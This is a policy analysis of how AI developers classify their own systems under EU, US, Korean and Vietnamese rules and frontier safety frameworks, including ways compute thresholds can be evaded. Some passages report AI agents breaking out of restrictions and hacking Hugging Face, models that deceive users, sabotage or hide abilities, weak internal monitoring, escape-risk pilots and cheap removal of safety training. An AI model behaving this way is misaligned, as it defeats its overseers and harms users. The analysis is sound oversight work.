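There is no record yet of how providers use the filter, but an early classification exercise and the New York hiring law on which the warning about "null compliance" is based provide relevant evidence.

The appliedAI Initiative's 2023 study of 106 AI systems classified 18% as high-risk, 42% as low-risk and about 40% as unclear, so the true high-risk share could have been anywhere from 18% to 58%. The study is now mainly of historical interest because it used drafts of the Act from before the filter took its final form. Many of the unclear cases concerned employment, critical infrastructure, law enforcement and product safety, and the Commission's draft examples would now settle some of the employment cases. The study measured uncertainty among people trying to find the right answer, so it can't show how companies behave when they would prefer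 a particular answer.

New York City's Local Law 144, which the city began enforcing in July 2023, provides evidence on that question. It requires employers that use certain automated hiring tools to have an independent auditor check them for bias every year, publish a summary of the results, and notify applicants. The law covers a tool only if the tool's output substantially assists or replaces human discretion. Under the city's narrow definition, the output has to be the only factor, outweigh every other criterion, or overrule conclusions from other factors. An employer can therefore decide that the law doesn't apply because its recruiters also consider other things, and it doesn't have to tell anyone.

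In *Null Compliance* (2024), Lucas Wright and colleagues had 155 student investigators search the websites of 391 employers for the documents the law requires. They found audit reports from 18 employers, or about 5%, and notices to applicants from 13. The other employers may have broken the law or not been covered by it, so the study doesn't establish a violation rate.

The New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, examined the city's enforcement in a December 2025 report. The responsible agency relied mainly on complaints and had received only two about these tools in two years. When the auditors made test calls to the city's complaint line, 75% never reached the right agency. The agency had also reviewed 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance, while the auditors found at least 17 potential violations at the same companies. The auditors didn't prove each violation,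 but the gap is too large to be explained by a few borderline cases.

Complaints are a poor way to find this kind of violation, because rejected applicants rarely know that software ranked them, let alone how much weight a recruiter gave the result. The EU's rules are better than New York's in two respects. Under the Commission's draft, a hiring tool is on the Annex III list if it appreciably influences the decision, even if recruiters also consider other factors. Providers that use the filter also have to register, which gives authorities a starting point for checks. But a provider that says its system isn't on the list can stay silent, as the New York employers did.

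### Rulings in South Korea and Vietnam

South Korea and Vietnam also let the developer classify first, but both give it a formal way to ask the government for help.

South Korea's AI Basic Act, which took effect on 22 January 2026, puts heavier duties on "high-impact" AI, including systems that significantly affect people's rights in areas such as hiring and loan decisions. Under Article 33, a company that offers AI must check in advance whether its system is high-impact. It may ask the Ministry of Science and ICT to confirm the answer, and the ministry can consult an expert committee. The government has said it will not impose fines for at least the first year, and the maximum fine is only 30 million won, or about $20,000.

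Vietnam's Law on Artificial Intelligence, which took effect on 1 March 2026, divides AI systems into high, medium and low risk tiers. The provider chooses the tier before the system goes into use. A provider that can't determine the tier can send its technical documents to the Ministry of Science and Technology and ask for guidance. Providers of medium-risk and high-risk systems must keep a classification file and notify the ministry of the result.

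| | EU | South Korea | Vietnam |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who classifies first? | Provider | Company that offers the AI | Provider |
| Can it ask the government? | Informally, through a help desk or national authority | Yes, for confirmation | Yes, for guidance if the tier is unclear |
| Must it report a light classification? | Yes, if it uses the filter | No | Not for low risk |

In Vietnam, a provider has to notify the ministry only if it classifies its system as medium or high risk. To find systems classified too low, a regulator needs information about the providers that chose the low tier. The EU's register comes closer to providing that information, even after the deletions of 2026.

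A right to ask for a ruling mainly helps companies that want to classify correctly. It would have helped with many of the unclear cases in the appliedAI study, and it could keep a small company from paying for high-risk compliance out of caution. The European Commission suggests that providers in doubt ask its AI Act service desk or a national authority, but the draft doesn't create a procedure that ends in a formal decision.

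A ruling could also make a fine easier to impose. If a ministry has told a company that its CV tool is high-impact and the company sells it as something else, the company can hardly claim an honest mistake. A company that suspects the answer will be unwelcome therefore has a reason not to ask, and neither country requires it to. A company that does ask also supplies the description on which the ministry relies. The seller of the CV tool could ask about software that "organises applications", omit that it puts them in order, and receive a favourable answer for a product that differs from the one it sells.

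## How reliable are the capability tiers that frontier developers declare for themselves?

Frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose models, write their own capability tiers and decide when a model has reached one. They can also change the conditions for each tier, unlike providers that use the Article 6(3) filter, which must meet conditions that lawmakers wrote. Their declarations are still informative, because companies have sometimes placed a model in a higher tier before they were sure it belonged there. A declaration that a model is below a threshold is less reliable. It usually depends on judgement as well as tests, and outside reviewers who saw some of Anthropic's unpublished evidence were less confident than Anthropic.

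### How the companies define their tiers

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), in effect since 8 July 2026, sets four thresholds, two of which concern chemical and biological weapons. A model reaches the lower of these if it could significantly help people with a basic technical background, such as a science degree, to make and use a weapon capable of catastrophic damage. It reaches the higher one if it could replace the few leading experts that a well-funded team would need to develop a new weapon. The other two thresholds cover AI systems with enough access and skill to sabotage important work, and AI that automates research.

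Anthropic would consider the research threshold crossed if its models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if automation had plausibly doubled the rate of AI progress and further acceleration seemed likely. Doubling the rate means fitting two years of progress into one. If computing power and algorithmic efficiency each triple in a normal year, effective computing power grows 3 × 3 = 9 times. At double the rate, it would grow 9 × 9 = 81 times. Applying the doubling condition requires estimating how fast the field would have moved without AI's help, which no test measures directly.

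Applying the weapons thresholds also requires judgement. Before releasing Claude Mythos 5.1, Anthropic concluded "with some uncertainty" that the model had reached the lower threshold but not the higher one.

Anthropic's specialists draft a Risk Report every three to six months. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, an employee in charge of the company's scaling policy, decide whether the report's assessment is adequate. The board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate oversight body, normally receive the decision afterwards. They have to approve the report only if the case for going ahead depends heavily on the argument that other companies' models create similar risks anyway.

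The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework has two capability tiers, High and Critical, in each of three fields: biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. A model is High in cybersecurity if, for example, it could attack reasonably well-defended targets from start to finish without human help. OpenAI must have safeguards in place before it releases a High model and while it is still developing a Critical one.

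The September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework uses "critical capability levels" for dangers such as cyberattacks, weapons, harmful manipulation and automated AI research. The company also sets alert thresholds below these levels, so it has time to prepare before a model reaches a critical level.

| | Anthropic (July 2026) | OpenAI (April 2025) | Google DeepMind (September 2025) |
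|---|---|---|---|
| Who decides | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer | Company leadership, advised by a staff safety group | Internal governance bodies |
| What the company publishes | Risk Reports with redactions, and a system card for each major model | Classification and test results in system cards | Test summaries in model cards and safety reports |

Companies revise these documents often, so some details from 2025 may have changed. The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought* reports that OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after some of its AI agents broke out of their restrictions.

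### Thresholds that change

Anthropic's earlier policies tied each tier to fixed consequences. According to *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research institute GovAI, the first version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* committed the company to pause development if it couldn't put adequate protections in place before reaching the next level. The May 2025 version, since replaced, allowed the company to deploy a model that was far enough below the thresholds, or one that had crossed a threshold if the required safeguards were ready.

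Version 3.0 replaced this approach in February 2026. Anthropic now separates what it plans to do itself from what it recommends for the whole industry, and says it can't commit to following the industry recommendations on its own. It argues that if a careful developer paused while others continued, the least careful ones would set the pace. It also stopped listing specific controls for future capability levels because it had found such lists too rigid.

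In the deterrence model, this lowers c, the cost a company avoids by classifying its model in a lower tier. A developer has less reason to deny that a model has crossed a threshold if crossing it triggers fewer fixed duties. But outsiders can then infer less from the tier about how well the developer protects the model.

Anthropic issued five versions of the policy between 24 February and 8 July 2026, and three of the four updates after version 3.0 changed the wording of a threshold. Under the July update, the research threshold isn't crossed if AI tools make progress dramatically faster than it would otherwise be, but the overall pace stays constant or slows for other reasons. This rule is defensible, since the threshold is meant to detect the start of runaway self-improvement. It also means AI could do a much larger share of the company's research without moving the company into a higher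 tier.

Anthropic appears to have found the earlier research threshold difficult to apply. In February 2026, shortly before the rewrite, Anthropic (2026) decided that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed it, but said that ruling out the threshold required "assessments that are more subjective than we would like". The classification mattered less because the company published a report on the model's sabotage risks even though the model officially remained in the lower tier.

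Anthropic has also disclosed failures to follow its own policy. A review of the policy's first year found that the company had finished one set of evaluations three days late and that some tests lacked basic methods for getting the best performance out of a model. The company judged that these lapses created minimal risk. Weak testing still matters for classification because it makes a model look less capable than it is.

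### How California and New York use the frameworks

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) turned these voluntary documents into legal obligations in January 2026. It requires frontier developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to publish a safety framework and follow it. Very similar rules in New York's RAISE Act take effect on 1 January 2027. Both laws use a training compute threshold of 10^26 FLOP to identify frontier models, so a developer can't avoid them by describing a model as ordinary.

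Within that scope, the developer has wide discretion. Under SB 53, the framework must explain how the developer defines and assesses thresholds for catastrophic risk, but the law doesn't set them. Kwon and Casper (2026), in *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation*, point out that under both laws the developer also explains how it decides when a model has changed enough to require new disclosures. They describe similar discretion in the EU's code of practice for general-purpose models, which lets signatories define their own risk tiers and acceptable level of risk. The EU AI Act still determines which models are covered.

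What a developer risks therefore depends on how it avoids the higher tier:

- If it skips a safeguard that its framework clearly requires, it breaks SB 53.
- If it tells the public that a model is below a threshold when its own tests show otherwise, it may have made a materially false or misleading statement, which SB 53 also prohibits. The developer has a defence if it made the statement in good faith and the statement was reasonable in the circumstances.
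- If it rewrites the threshold so that the model no longer reaches it, it generally complies as long as it publishes the change and its reasons within 30 days.

California's fines are at most $1 million per violation, and only the state's attorney general can seek them. New York's maximum is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. For a company with $500 million in annual revenue, $1 million is 0.2% of a year's sales. Suppose a higher tier would cost a developer $20 million by delaying a launch. If the developer declared a lower tier to avoid the delay, it would still come out $19 million ahead after a $1 million fine, even if it was certain to get caught. California's attorney general would have to prove at least 20 separate violations to remove the gain. The fines alone are a weak deterrent, though a public finding that a company had lied about catastrophic risk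 could cost it much more in lost customers.

It may also be unclear which document is legally enforceable. Anthropic says it addresses the requirements of laws such as SB 53 in compliance frameworks separate from its Responsible Scaling Policy. California may therefore be unable to enforce a promise that appears only in the policy, although a false statement about the policy could still be unlawful.

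The reporting rules in SB 53 also have gaps. Most of the incidents that developers have to report involve death, injury or catastrophic harm. In July 2026, OpenAI's models hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. According to The Next Web, the incident didn't trigger the law, and the public learned of it because OpenAI disclosed it. OpenAI, which had lobbied against the bill in 2025, then called for a stronger law. Fortune (2026) quotes an expert who thought a stronger law might also help OpenAI by hindering its competitors.

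### Two disputed classifications

When OpenAI released GPT-4.5 in February 2025, it wrote in the system card, a document describing the model and its safety tests, that GPT-4.5 was "not a frontier model". The card also called it OpenAI's largest language model. OpenAI argued that the model had no new frontier capabilities compared with OpenAI's earlier reasoning models, which had outperformed it on most tests of dangerous capabilities. Critics found the label hard to reconcile with the model's size and with OpenAI promoting it as its best model for chat. OpenAI removed the label from a later version of the card.

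Whether OpenAI labeled GPT-4.5 a frontier model could have mattered because companies had made voluntary safety commitments to governments that applied only to frontier models. The label seems to have changed little, since OpenAI still tested GPT-4.5 under its framework and rated it a medium risk. At the time, no authority had a law on frontier models to enforce. California law now treats any model trained with more than 10^26 FLOP as a frontier model, regardless of how its developer labels it.

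The dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model released in February 2026, was more about what its tier required of OpenAI than about the tier itself. OpenAI had classified the model as High in cybersecurity, the first of its models in that tier. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, complained that OpenAI then released it without safeguards that the framework required for such models. These safeguards are supposed to stop a model from acting deceptively, sabotaging safety research or hiding its abilities. If the complaint was right, OpenAI broke SB 53 about a month after the law took effect.

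According to Fortune (2026), OpenAI replied that the group had misread the framework, but it conceded that the wording was "ambiguous". OpenAI had explained in the safety report for GPT-5.3-Codex that it considered the extra safeguards necessary only if a model combined high cyber capability with the ability to work independently over long periods. It said its tests hadn't found that ability to work independently in GPT-5.3-Codex.

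OpenAI's staff may have always intended this interpretation, because a model that can't act alone for long has fewer chances to sabotage anything. But OpenAI wrote the ambiguous sentence, chose the less demanding interpretation and tested whether the model met the extra condition. Courts often interpret an ambiguous contract against the party that drafted it. SB 53 has no such rule for safety frameworks, so a vague framework can carry less legal risk for a developer than a precise one. The attorney general doesn't appear to have taken any public action over the complaint, so the legal question remains unresolved.

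### When companies chose caution

Companies have also accepted heavier duties before they were sure a model required them. In May 2025, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with its ASL-3 protections, a stricter set of safeguards designed mainly to keep the model from being stolen or helping with weapons. The company hadn't established that the model had crossed the relevant threshold, but said it could no longer clearly rule this out, as it had for earlier models. OpenAI similarly called its cyber classification of GPT-5.3-Codex precautionary.

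This is close to a presumption in favour of the higher tier, because uncertainty led to more protection. However, eight days before it activated ASL-3, Anthropic narrowed the tier's security standard to exclude protection against sophisticated insiders. Anthropic explained that the danger at this level came from large numbers of users getting around the safeguards, and that the few employees able to steal the model added little to it. That may well be correct, but the company was able to make the higher tier less demanding just before entering it, and no taxpayer or employer can do that with a legal category.

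A correct tier doesn't ensure that the safeguards work, either. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a blog post for security specialists, notes that Anthropic disclosed an eleven-month gap in the classifiers it uses to screen for dangerous requests. The company hadn't noticed the gap earlier, and it revised its assessment of chemical and biological risk as a result.

A company may also find it easier to be cautious about some dangers than about others. If its tests show that a new model deceives users and goes beyond its assigned tasks, the company has commercial as well as safety reasons to hold it back, because such a model is also a poor product. There is often no commercial reason to hold back a model that could help someone make a pathogen, because ordinary customers never notice that ability. A company that delays a badly behaved model might therefore still classify a well-behaved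 but dangerous one too low.

### What outside reviewers found

The best evidence on how reliable a company's declarations are comes from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models for dangerous capabilities. METR reviewed parts of Anthropic's Risk Reports three times in 2026.

In May, METR (2026) examined Anthropic's claim that its models carried a very low risk of catastrophe through automated research. METR had access to some unpublished material and concluded that Anthropic's report didn't adequately support the claim. Readers therefore couldn't rely on Anthropic's argument, though the risk may still have been very low.

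In October, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) assessed for METR whether Anthropic's models might cause a catastrophe by pursuing goals that nobody intended. Anthropic had just raised its own rating of this risk from "very low" to "low". The reviewers' best guess was that "low" was right, mainly because the models weren't capable enough to do such damage. They gave much less credit to Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. They thought the evidence in Anthropic's report fell far short of ruling out misalignment with confidence, and they weren't confident that the company's methods would reveal a higher risk if there was one.

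After reading examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version, the reviewers thought its monitoring of its own models was weaker than the published evidence suggested. They still agreed with the overall rating because it depended heavily on the models' limited capabilities. That reason for agreeing will weaken as models improve, even if Anthropic's safeguards stay the same.

Jurkovic and colleagues based their review solely on Anthropic's internal version of the report and described the review as relatively lightweight. Anthropic had the right to veto the review's publication and to redact any part of it, though it made no redactions and the reviewers didn't change their conclusions.

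The third review came closest to disputing a tier. In November, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models as of 15 July was low, but found it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold for automated research. Anthropic had revised its definition of the research threshold one week before 15 July.

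METR had much greater access for this review, but readers have to take more of it on trust. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published the same day, states that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, though METR could freely publish its main conclusions about risk. Anthropic said it redacted confidential information that could help other developers move faster. This problem is hard to avoid with automated research because the facts that would prove a company has reached the tier are also among its most valuable trade secrets.

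Anthropic deserves some credit for letting METR publish these criticisms. Its policy requires a full external review only when the company concludes that a model has crossed the research threshold and also omits from its public report information that outsiders would need to judge the risk. The Long-Term Benefit Trust can also request a review. Without such a request, the policy does not require Anthropic to let an outsider check its decision that a model is below the threshold, even if that decision is wrong.

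### Models used only inside the company

A developer can use a model internally for months before the public hears of it, and may never release it. Anthropic's August 2026 *Risk Report* covers an unreleased system, "Model 2", which was then slightly more capable overall than anything the company had released. Kwon and Casper explain that such models may be more dangerous than public ones because companies often give staff versions without the usual refusals, and may let a model change code, start training runs or direct other AI systems. There are also no outside users to notice if something goes wrong.

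SB 53 and the RAISE Act both address internal use, but incompletely. The developer's framework must cover risks from internal use, including the risk that a model evades oversight. The developer must also review its risk assessments before it releases a model or uses it "extensively" inside the company, but neither law defines "extensively". The rule probably covers a model that writes most of the company's code and probably not one that 20 researchers try for a week, but the developer decides the cases in between.

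Developers must also send the state a confidential summary of their internal risk assessments every quarter. Kwon and Casper object that a regulator receives the company's conclusions without the test data behind them and cannot independently check either. In their example, a company assesses a model in January, then retrains it and connects it to new tools every day in February. By March the model may be much more capable, but if the company considers each change minor, it has nothing new to disclose until the next summary is due.

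New York requires large developers to register, so the state knows which developers to ask but not which models they run internally. California has no register, but it protects employees who report serious safety concerns. Employees may be more useful than a register for finding out about internal models, since they are often the only people outside management who know that a powerful model exists.

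Other rules leave a wider gap for models that stay inside a company. Kwon and Casper find that EU regulators mainly receive a general description of the company's safety procedures, because detailed reports on a model aren't due until it goes on the market. A federal bill introduced in September 2025 would have banned developers from deploying advanced models that didn't meet its requirements. It defined deployment as release outside the developer's custody, so the ban wouldn't have covered internal use.

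Anthropic's policy goes further than these rules by requiring the company to publish an analysis within 30 days of determining that an internal model creates significantly greater risks than those it has already analysed in public. Because the deadline runs from Anthropic's own determination, a slow or mistaken assessment delays it. Developers can also volunteer for outside checks. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part in a pilot assessment of whether AI agents working inside the companies might escape human control.

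### A government threshold that developers may ignore

The US federal government has begun to set its own capability threshold. Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, which President Trump signed on 2 June 2026, creates a category called "covered frontier model" for AI with advanced cyber capabilities. The order directs several agencies to develop a classified process for testing models. The Director of the National Security Agency (NSA) determines the threshold after consulting other officials.

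The developer therefore has no control over the definition, unlike with the tiers in its own framework. It also can't easily train a model to score just below a threshold when the tests are secret, although the agencies may share assessments with developers where appropriate. The secrecy also prevents independent researchers from checking whether the tests are any good or whether the NSA applies them consistently.

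Developers choose whether to have the government apply the threshold to their models. They can ask the government whether a model under development qualifies, and give the government access to it for up to 30 days before other trusted partners receive it. The order expressly rules out using these provisions to create a mandatory licence or approval. A developer that never submits its model can describe it however it likes without penalty under the order.

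*A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (Toh and Jain, 2026) describes self-assignment by developers as fast but lacking independent verification, and proposes that independent evaluation bodies define and oversee the tiers. The order gives the NSA part of that role. Developers have reasons to cooperate, since the government can warn them about dangerous capabilities and help choose which organisations get early access to strengthen their defences. These reasons are strongest for a company that already expects its model to qualify and plans to say so, and much weaker for one that hopes to present a powerful model as an ordinary one.

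## How well does a compute threshold resist manipulation?

A compute threshold is harder to manipulate than a developer's own description of its model, because the size of a training run depends on how many chips ran and for how long. It works less well against developers that report their compute truthfully but arrange to stay below the threshold. They can often get similar abilities while using less of the compute that counts toward it, for example by training a small model on a large one's output.

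### Two ways to estimate training compute

The usual estimate for a language model is

C ≈ 6ND,

where C is the training compute in FLOP, N is the number of parameters (the internal values that training adjusts), and D is the number of tokens, or pieces of text, in the training data. For each token, the model performs about two operations per parameter to make a prediction, and training needs about four more to correct the parameters afterwards.

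Meta reported that its Llama 3.1 model had 405 billion parameters and that it trained the model on 15.6 trillion tokens. This gives

6 × (4.05 × 10^11) × (1.56 × 10^13) ≈ 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP,

which is above the EU's threshold of 10^25 but below the 10^26 in SB 53 and the RAISE Act. A model with 70 billion parameters and 15 trillion tokens comes to 6.3 × 10^24 FLOP, below both.

| Parameters | Tokens | Training compute | Above 10^25 (EU)? | Above 10^26 (US states)? |
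|---|---|---|---|---|
| 405 billion | 15.6 trillion | 3.8 × 10^25 | Yes | No |
| 70 billion | 15 trillion | 6.3 × 10^24 | No | No |
| 70 billion | 36 trillion | 1.5 × 10^25 | Yes | No |

The third row shows why an outsider can't work out a model's tier from its size alone. A 70-billion-parameter model crosses the EU threshold at about 24 trillion training tokens, and developers rarely publish how many tokens they used.

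The other method estimates compute from the hardware, by multiplying the number of chips by the seconds they ran, their top speed, and the share of that speed they achieved. An Nvidia H100 chip can perform about 989 trillion operations a second. At half that speed, 10^25 FLOP takes about 5.6 million chip-hours, or 10,000 chips running for 23 days. Because both methods estimate the compute used in the same training run, an authority can use one to check the other.

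### Articles 51 and 52

Article 51 presumes that a model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP has high-impact capabilities, which are defined as capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. This standard rises as the best models improve, but the compute threshold stays the same until the Commission changes it.

Under the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), a provider should estimate a model's total training compute before the main training run starts, because the two-week deadline for notifying the Commission can start before training ends. If the estimate is below the threshold, the provider must keep tracking compute for the model's whole life, because later training adds to the total. In the notification, the provider gives the total to two significant digits and explains how it reached that figure.

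A provider can contest the presumption in its notification, for example with benchmark results, or forecasts of them if training hasn't finished. The arguments have to "manifestly" call the presumption into question, and the Commission also considers how far the model exceeds the threshold. Safeguards don't count, so a model that could help with cyberattacks stays in the tier even if it refuses such requests. The heavier duties continue to apply while the Commission decides. If the Commission accepts the arguments, the duties end when it informs the provider. The provider must notify the Commission again if the facts change substantially.

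When the European Commission designates a model below the threshold, it applies the criteria in Annex XIII, which include the model's size, data, compute, benchmark results and reach. Reach counts as high if at least 10,000 registered business users in the EU have access to the model. The Commission says that a model's autonomy or use of tools can also be decisive. The provider of a designated model can ask for a reassessment after six months if it has new reasons.

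These rules give a developer a reason to stay just below the threshold. A developer that conceals a model above the threshold owes the heavier duties from the moment the model crossed it, and the Commission can fine the developer for failing to notify. If the developer instead keeps the model at 9 × 10^24 FLOP and the Commission later designates the model, the duties start only when the Commission informs the developer.

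A model below the threshold can still be as capable as the most advanced models, and Article 51 then puts it in the top tier without any designation. But under the guidelines, only compute triggers the duty to notify. Below the threshold, the EU therefore relies on self-classification again. The provider decides whether its model is that capable, and if it concludes that the model isn't, it doesn't have to tell anyone.

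The public can't easily help find missing models either. The European Commission's *Article 52* requires the Commission to publish and update a list of systemic-risk models, but no such list appears to be public as of early December 2026. There also seems to be no public record of a provider trying to rebut the presumption.

### What counts as training compute?

As a general rule, providers should include all compute that contributes to a model's capabilities. The guidelines then settle some of the harder cases:

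| Include | Leave out |
|---|---|
| The main training run and later fine-tuning | Safety tests and other evaluations |
| Generating private synthetic data, including samples the developer discards | Generating synthetic data that is publicly accessible |
| Training an existing model whose parameters go into the new one | Training a larger model whose outputs the new one learns to imitate |
| | Failed experiments, and research that helps only through lessons people learn |

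Providers can use any method they believe is accurate to within 30% of the figure they report. A provider that reports 9.5 × 10^24 FLOP could therefore have used up to about 1.2 × 10^25 and still be within the margin. The margin is meant for honest uncertainty, but an authority would struggle to prove that a provider had deliberately chosen the low end. The problem affects few models. *Scoping and Definitions Comments* (Arnold and Bernardo, 2025) points out that models usually differ by orders of magnitude, so most developers know which side of the threshold they are on.

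The rule on synthetic data is easier to exploit. Suppose a developer expects to use 1.1 × 10^25 FLOP, including 2 × 10^24 to generate training text. If it publishes that text, it can leave out the compute used to generate it and report 9 × 10^24. The Commission's reason for the rule is that a developer may be unable to tell public synthetic text from other public text. That reason doesn't apply here, because the developer knows which text it generated. However, publishing the text would help the developer's competitors, which makes the strategy less attractive.

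Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, argue that such questions will multiply as training methods change. They ask, for example, whether compute should count twice when a training run fails and restarts, and what to do about a model that keeps learning after release. They also describe a large model that discovers a better AI model design, which its developer then uses to train a powerful successor with little compute. The Commission leaves out research that helps "only through lessons learnt by humans", but it's unclear whether this exclusion covers lessons learnt by an AI.

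Two US states could set the same threshold but count compute differently, so that the same model would be above it in one state and below it in the other. Ball and Ramakrishnan also warn that authorities might have to audit training practices at considerable cost without making anyone safer. However, a written rule that is slightly wrong can still be hard to manipulate. Developers gain most from unclear rules, and the Commission has resolved several of the largest uncertainties.

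### When another company modifies the model

A company that modifies someone else's model becomes the provider of the new version only if it significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The Commission's indicative criterion is whether the modification used more than one third of the original model's training compute. If the company can't find or estimate that figure, it uses one third of the relevant threshold instead, which is about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP for a systemic-risk model.

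One third of the 405-billion-parameter model's training compute is about 1.3 × 10^25 FLOP. Another company could therefore train the model further with more compute than the EU's threshold without reaching the indicative limit. The Commission chose a relative limit because the same change takes more compute on a larger model, and it accepts that few modifications currently reach the limit.

Some dangerous changes need very little compute. In 2023, Lermen, Rogers-Smith and Ladish removed most of the safety training from a 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 model with one chip and less than $200. The Commission could still treat such a change as significant because the one-third threshold is only indicative. But it would first have to learn of the change, and a company far below the threshold is unlikely to report itself.

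### Can a developer lie about the number?

Developers report their own compute. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) points out that the EU, the United States and the United Kingdom all lack an independent technical way to check the figures.

A large lie would be difficult to sustain, though. Suppose the developer of the 405-billion-parameter model reported 9 × 10^24 FLOP instead of 3.8 × 10^25. To match the formula, it would have to claim about 3.7 trillion training tokens. Its chip-hours and electricity use would still be about four times what the false figure implies, and many employees would know the real figures. The developer would have to falsify several records consistently, which is harder than misleadingly describing a CV-ranking tool as "preparatory".

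Cloud companies already record chip-hours, power use and network traffic to bill their customers. Ansari considers these records usable for monitoring now, but they don't cover developers that own their data centres, and each cloud company sees only its own part of a training run that a developer splits between several. Software that recognises AI training from such data has reached 95% accuracy, but nobody has systematically tested it against developers trying to disguise their work. Meters built into chips would provide better evidence, but they would take an estimated 18 months to four years to develop and another four years to become widespread.

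Small lies are more of a concern. A developer that used 1.1 × 10^25 FLOP and reported 9.5 × 10^24 would need to hide only about 14% of its compute, and could blame any discrepancy on uncertain assumptions about utilisation.

Early signs of cooperation with the EU are mixed. The European Commission reports that most of the relevant providers signed its code of practice and that its AI Office held technical discussions with them. But *EU AI Office would like companies to be more active on compliance* (Bertuzzi, 2026) reports an official's complaint in March 2026 that larger providers were hesitant to share information. AIAL's *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* (2026) found 39 of the training-data summaries that providers must publish and estimated that another 20 were missing. Anyone can look for a public summary, so providers might be even less careful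 with figures that only an authority can request.

Mätzler reports in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that the AI Office gained its enforcement powers on 2 August 2026 and sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August. The Office can also request the technical documentation of models below the threshold, which includes the computing resources used. Providers of qualifying open-source models below the threshold don't have to draw up that documentation, so an authority would have to request the compute figures specifically or estimate them from the published model.

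### Distillation from a larger model

In distillation, a developer trains a smaller model to imitate a larger one. The smaller model can learn to do much of what the larger one does, but the EU's rules leave out the compute used to train the larger model when counting the smaller model's compute.

Suppose a developer has already trained the 70-billion-parameter model on 15 trillion tokens. It then uses the 405-billion-parameter model to write another trillion tokens of private text, at roughly two operations per parameter per token, and trains the smaller model on them:

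| Step | Compute |
|---|---|
| Original training of the small model | 6.3 × 10^24 |
| Writing the new text with the large model | 0.8 × 10^24 |
| Training the small model on that text | 0.4 × 10^24 |
| Total that counts | 7.5 × 10^24 |

The small model stays below the threshold. If the 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP behind the large model counted too, the total would be about 4.6 × 10^25.

There is a reasonable case for not counting the compute used to train the original model when a new model learns from it. If another company built the original, the new model's developer may not know how much compute it took. Counting that compute could also put thousands of weak models in the top tier merely because they imitated a strong one. Arnold and Bernardo suggest that whether to count it should depend on the duty being imposed on developers. One set of paperwork may be enough for a large model and its smaller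 versions, but a rule against a dangerous use may need to cover the smaller versions too.

The developer may still owe duties for the large model even if it never sells access. In the Commission's view, a model is on the market if the company uses it internally for processes essential to a product or service. Producing training data for a commercial model might qualify, but the guidelines don't give that example. For the small model, the Commission would have to rely on designation, or the developer would have to judge for itself how capable the model is.

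### Compute spent when the model runs

Since late 2024, developers have also improved results by letting models work longer on each question. The extra compute doesn't count towards a training threshold. The 70-billion-parameter model needs about 1.4 × 10^16 FLOP to write 100,000 tokens of reasoning, a tiny fraction of its training compute. But a billion such answers would take 1.4 × 10^25 FLOP, more than twice the training total.

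Ansari (2026) suggests in *Beyond Training* that a model trained with only 10^24 FLOP might match one trained with 10^26 if the smaller model makes many attempts or reasons for longer. These figures are illustrative rather than measured, and the reduction in training compute would vary between tasks. Extra attempts help a lot when a program can check the answer, as in much of coding and mathematics, and less when nobody can tell which attempt is best.

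Ansari also cites four ways to avoid a training threshold that Pistillo and Villalobos identified: fine-tuning a smaller model, reusing parts of existing models, expanding a model, and using more compute when the model runs. The EU's counting rules partly address the first three because they include the compute used earlier to train parameters that go into a new model. They don't address the fourth, but if the developer trains its next model on private answers, the compute used to produce those answers counts toward the threshold as synthetic data generation.

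A threshold for run-time compute would be hard to apply because the same model could change tiers from one day to the next, depending on how long each customer lets it work. Ansari instead treats training thresholds as a first filter and looks for separate ways to monitor models in use. Arnold and Bernardo also defend the filter, arguing that a model with more training compute tends to perform better with the same run-time compute.

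### Does compute still track capability?

Recent evidence suggests that training compute is a good guide to which models lead the field, but that low compute does not reliably mean a model is safe to ignore.

DeepSeek-V3 has 671 billion parameters but uses only about 37 billion for each token, and DeepSeek trained it on 14.8 trillion tokens. With the active parameters as N, the formula gives 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP, a third of the EU threshold. In January 2025, the company released R1, which it built from V3 with comparatively little further training. R1 roughly matched OpenAI's o1, then one of the best reasoning models, on several tests of mathematics and coding. Ball and Ramakrishnan note that OpenAI's small o3-mini also matched the full-size o1 in those subjects only months later.

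More compute also doesn't guarantee a better model. For example, the research group Epoch AI estimated in September 2025 that OpenAI had probably used less training compute for GPT-5 than for GPT-4.5.

Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026), in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, studied 809 models released from 2022 to 2025. They found that higher training compute explained 80% to 90% of the differences in performance at the frontier. Away from the frontier, better methods greatly reduced the compute needed for a given level of performance, and a single company could train two models whose efficiency differed more than 40-fold.

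A regulator that wants to find the few most advanced models can still start with a compute threshold. But the threshold will miss some of the models that could help with a cyberattack, and developers that need the least compute to reach a given ability will be best able to stay below it.

### When training gets cheaper

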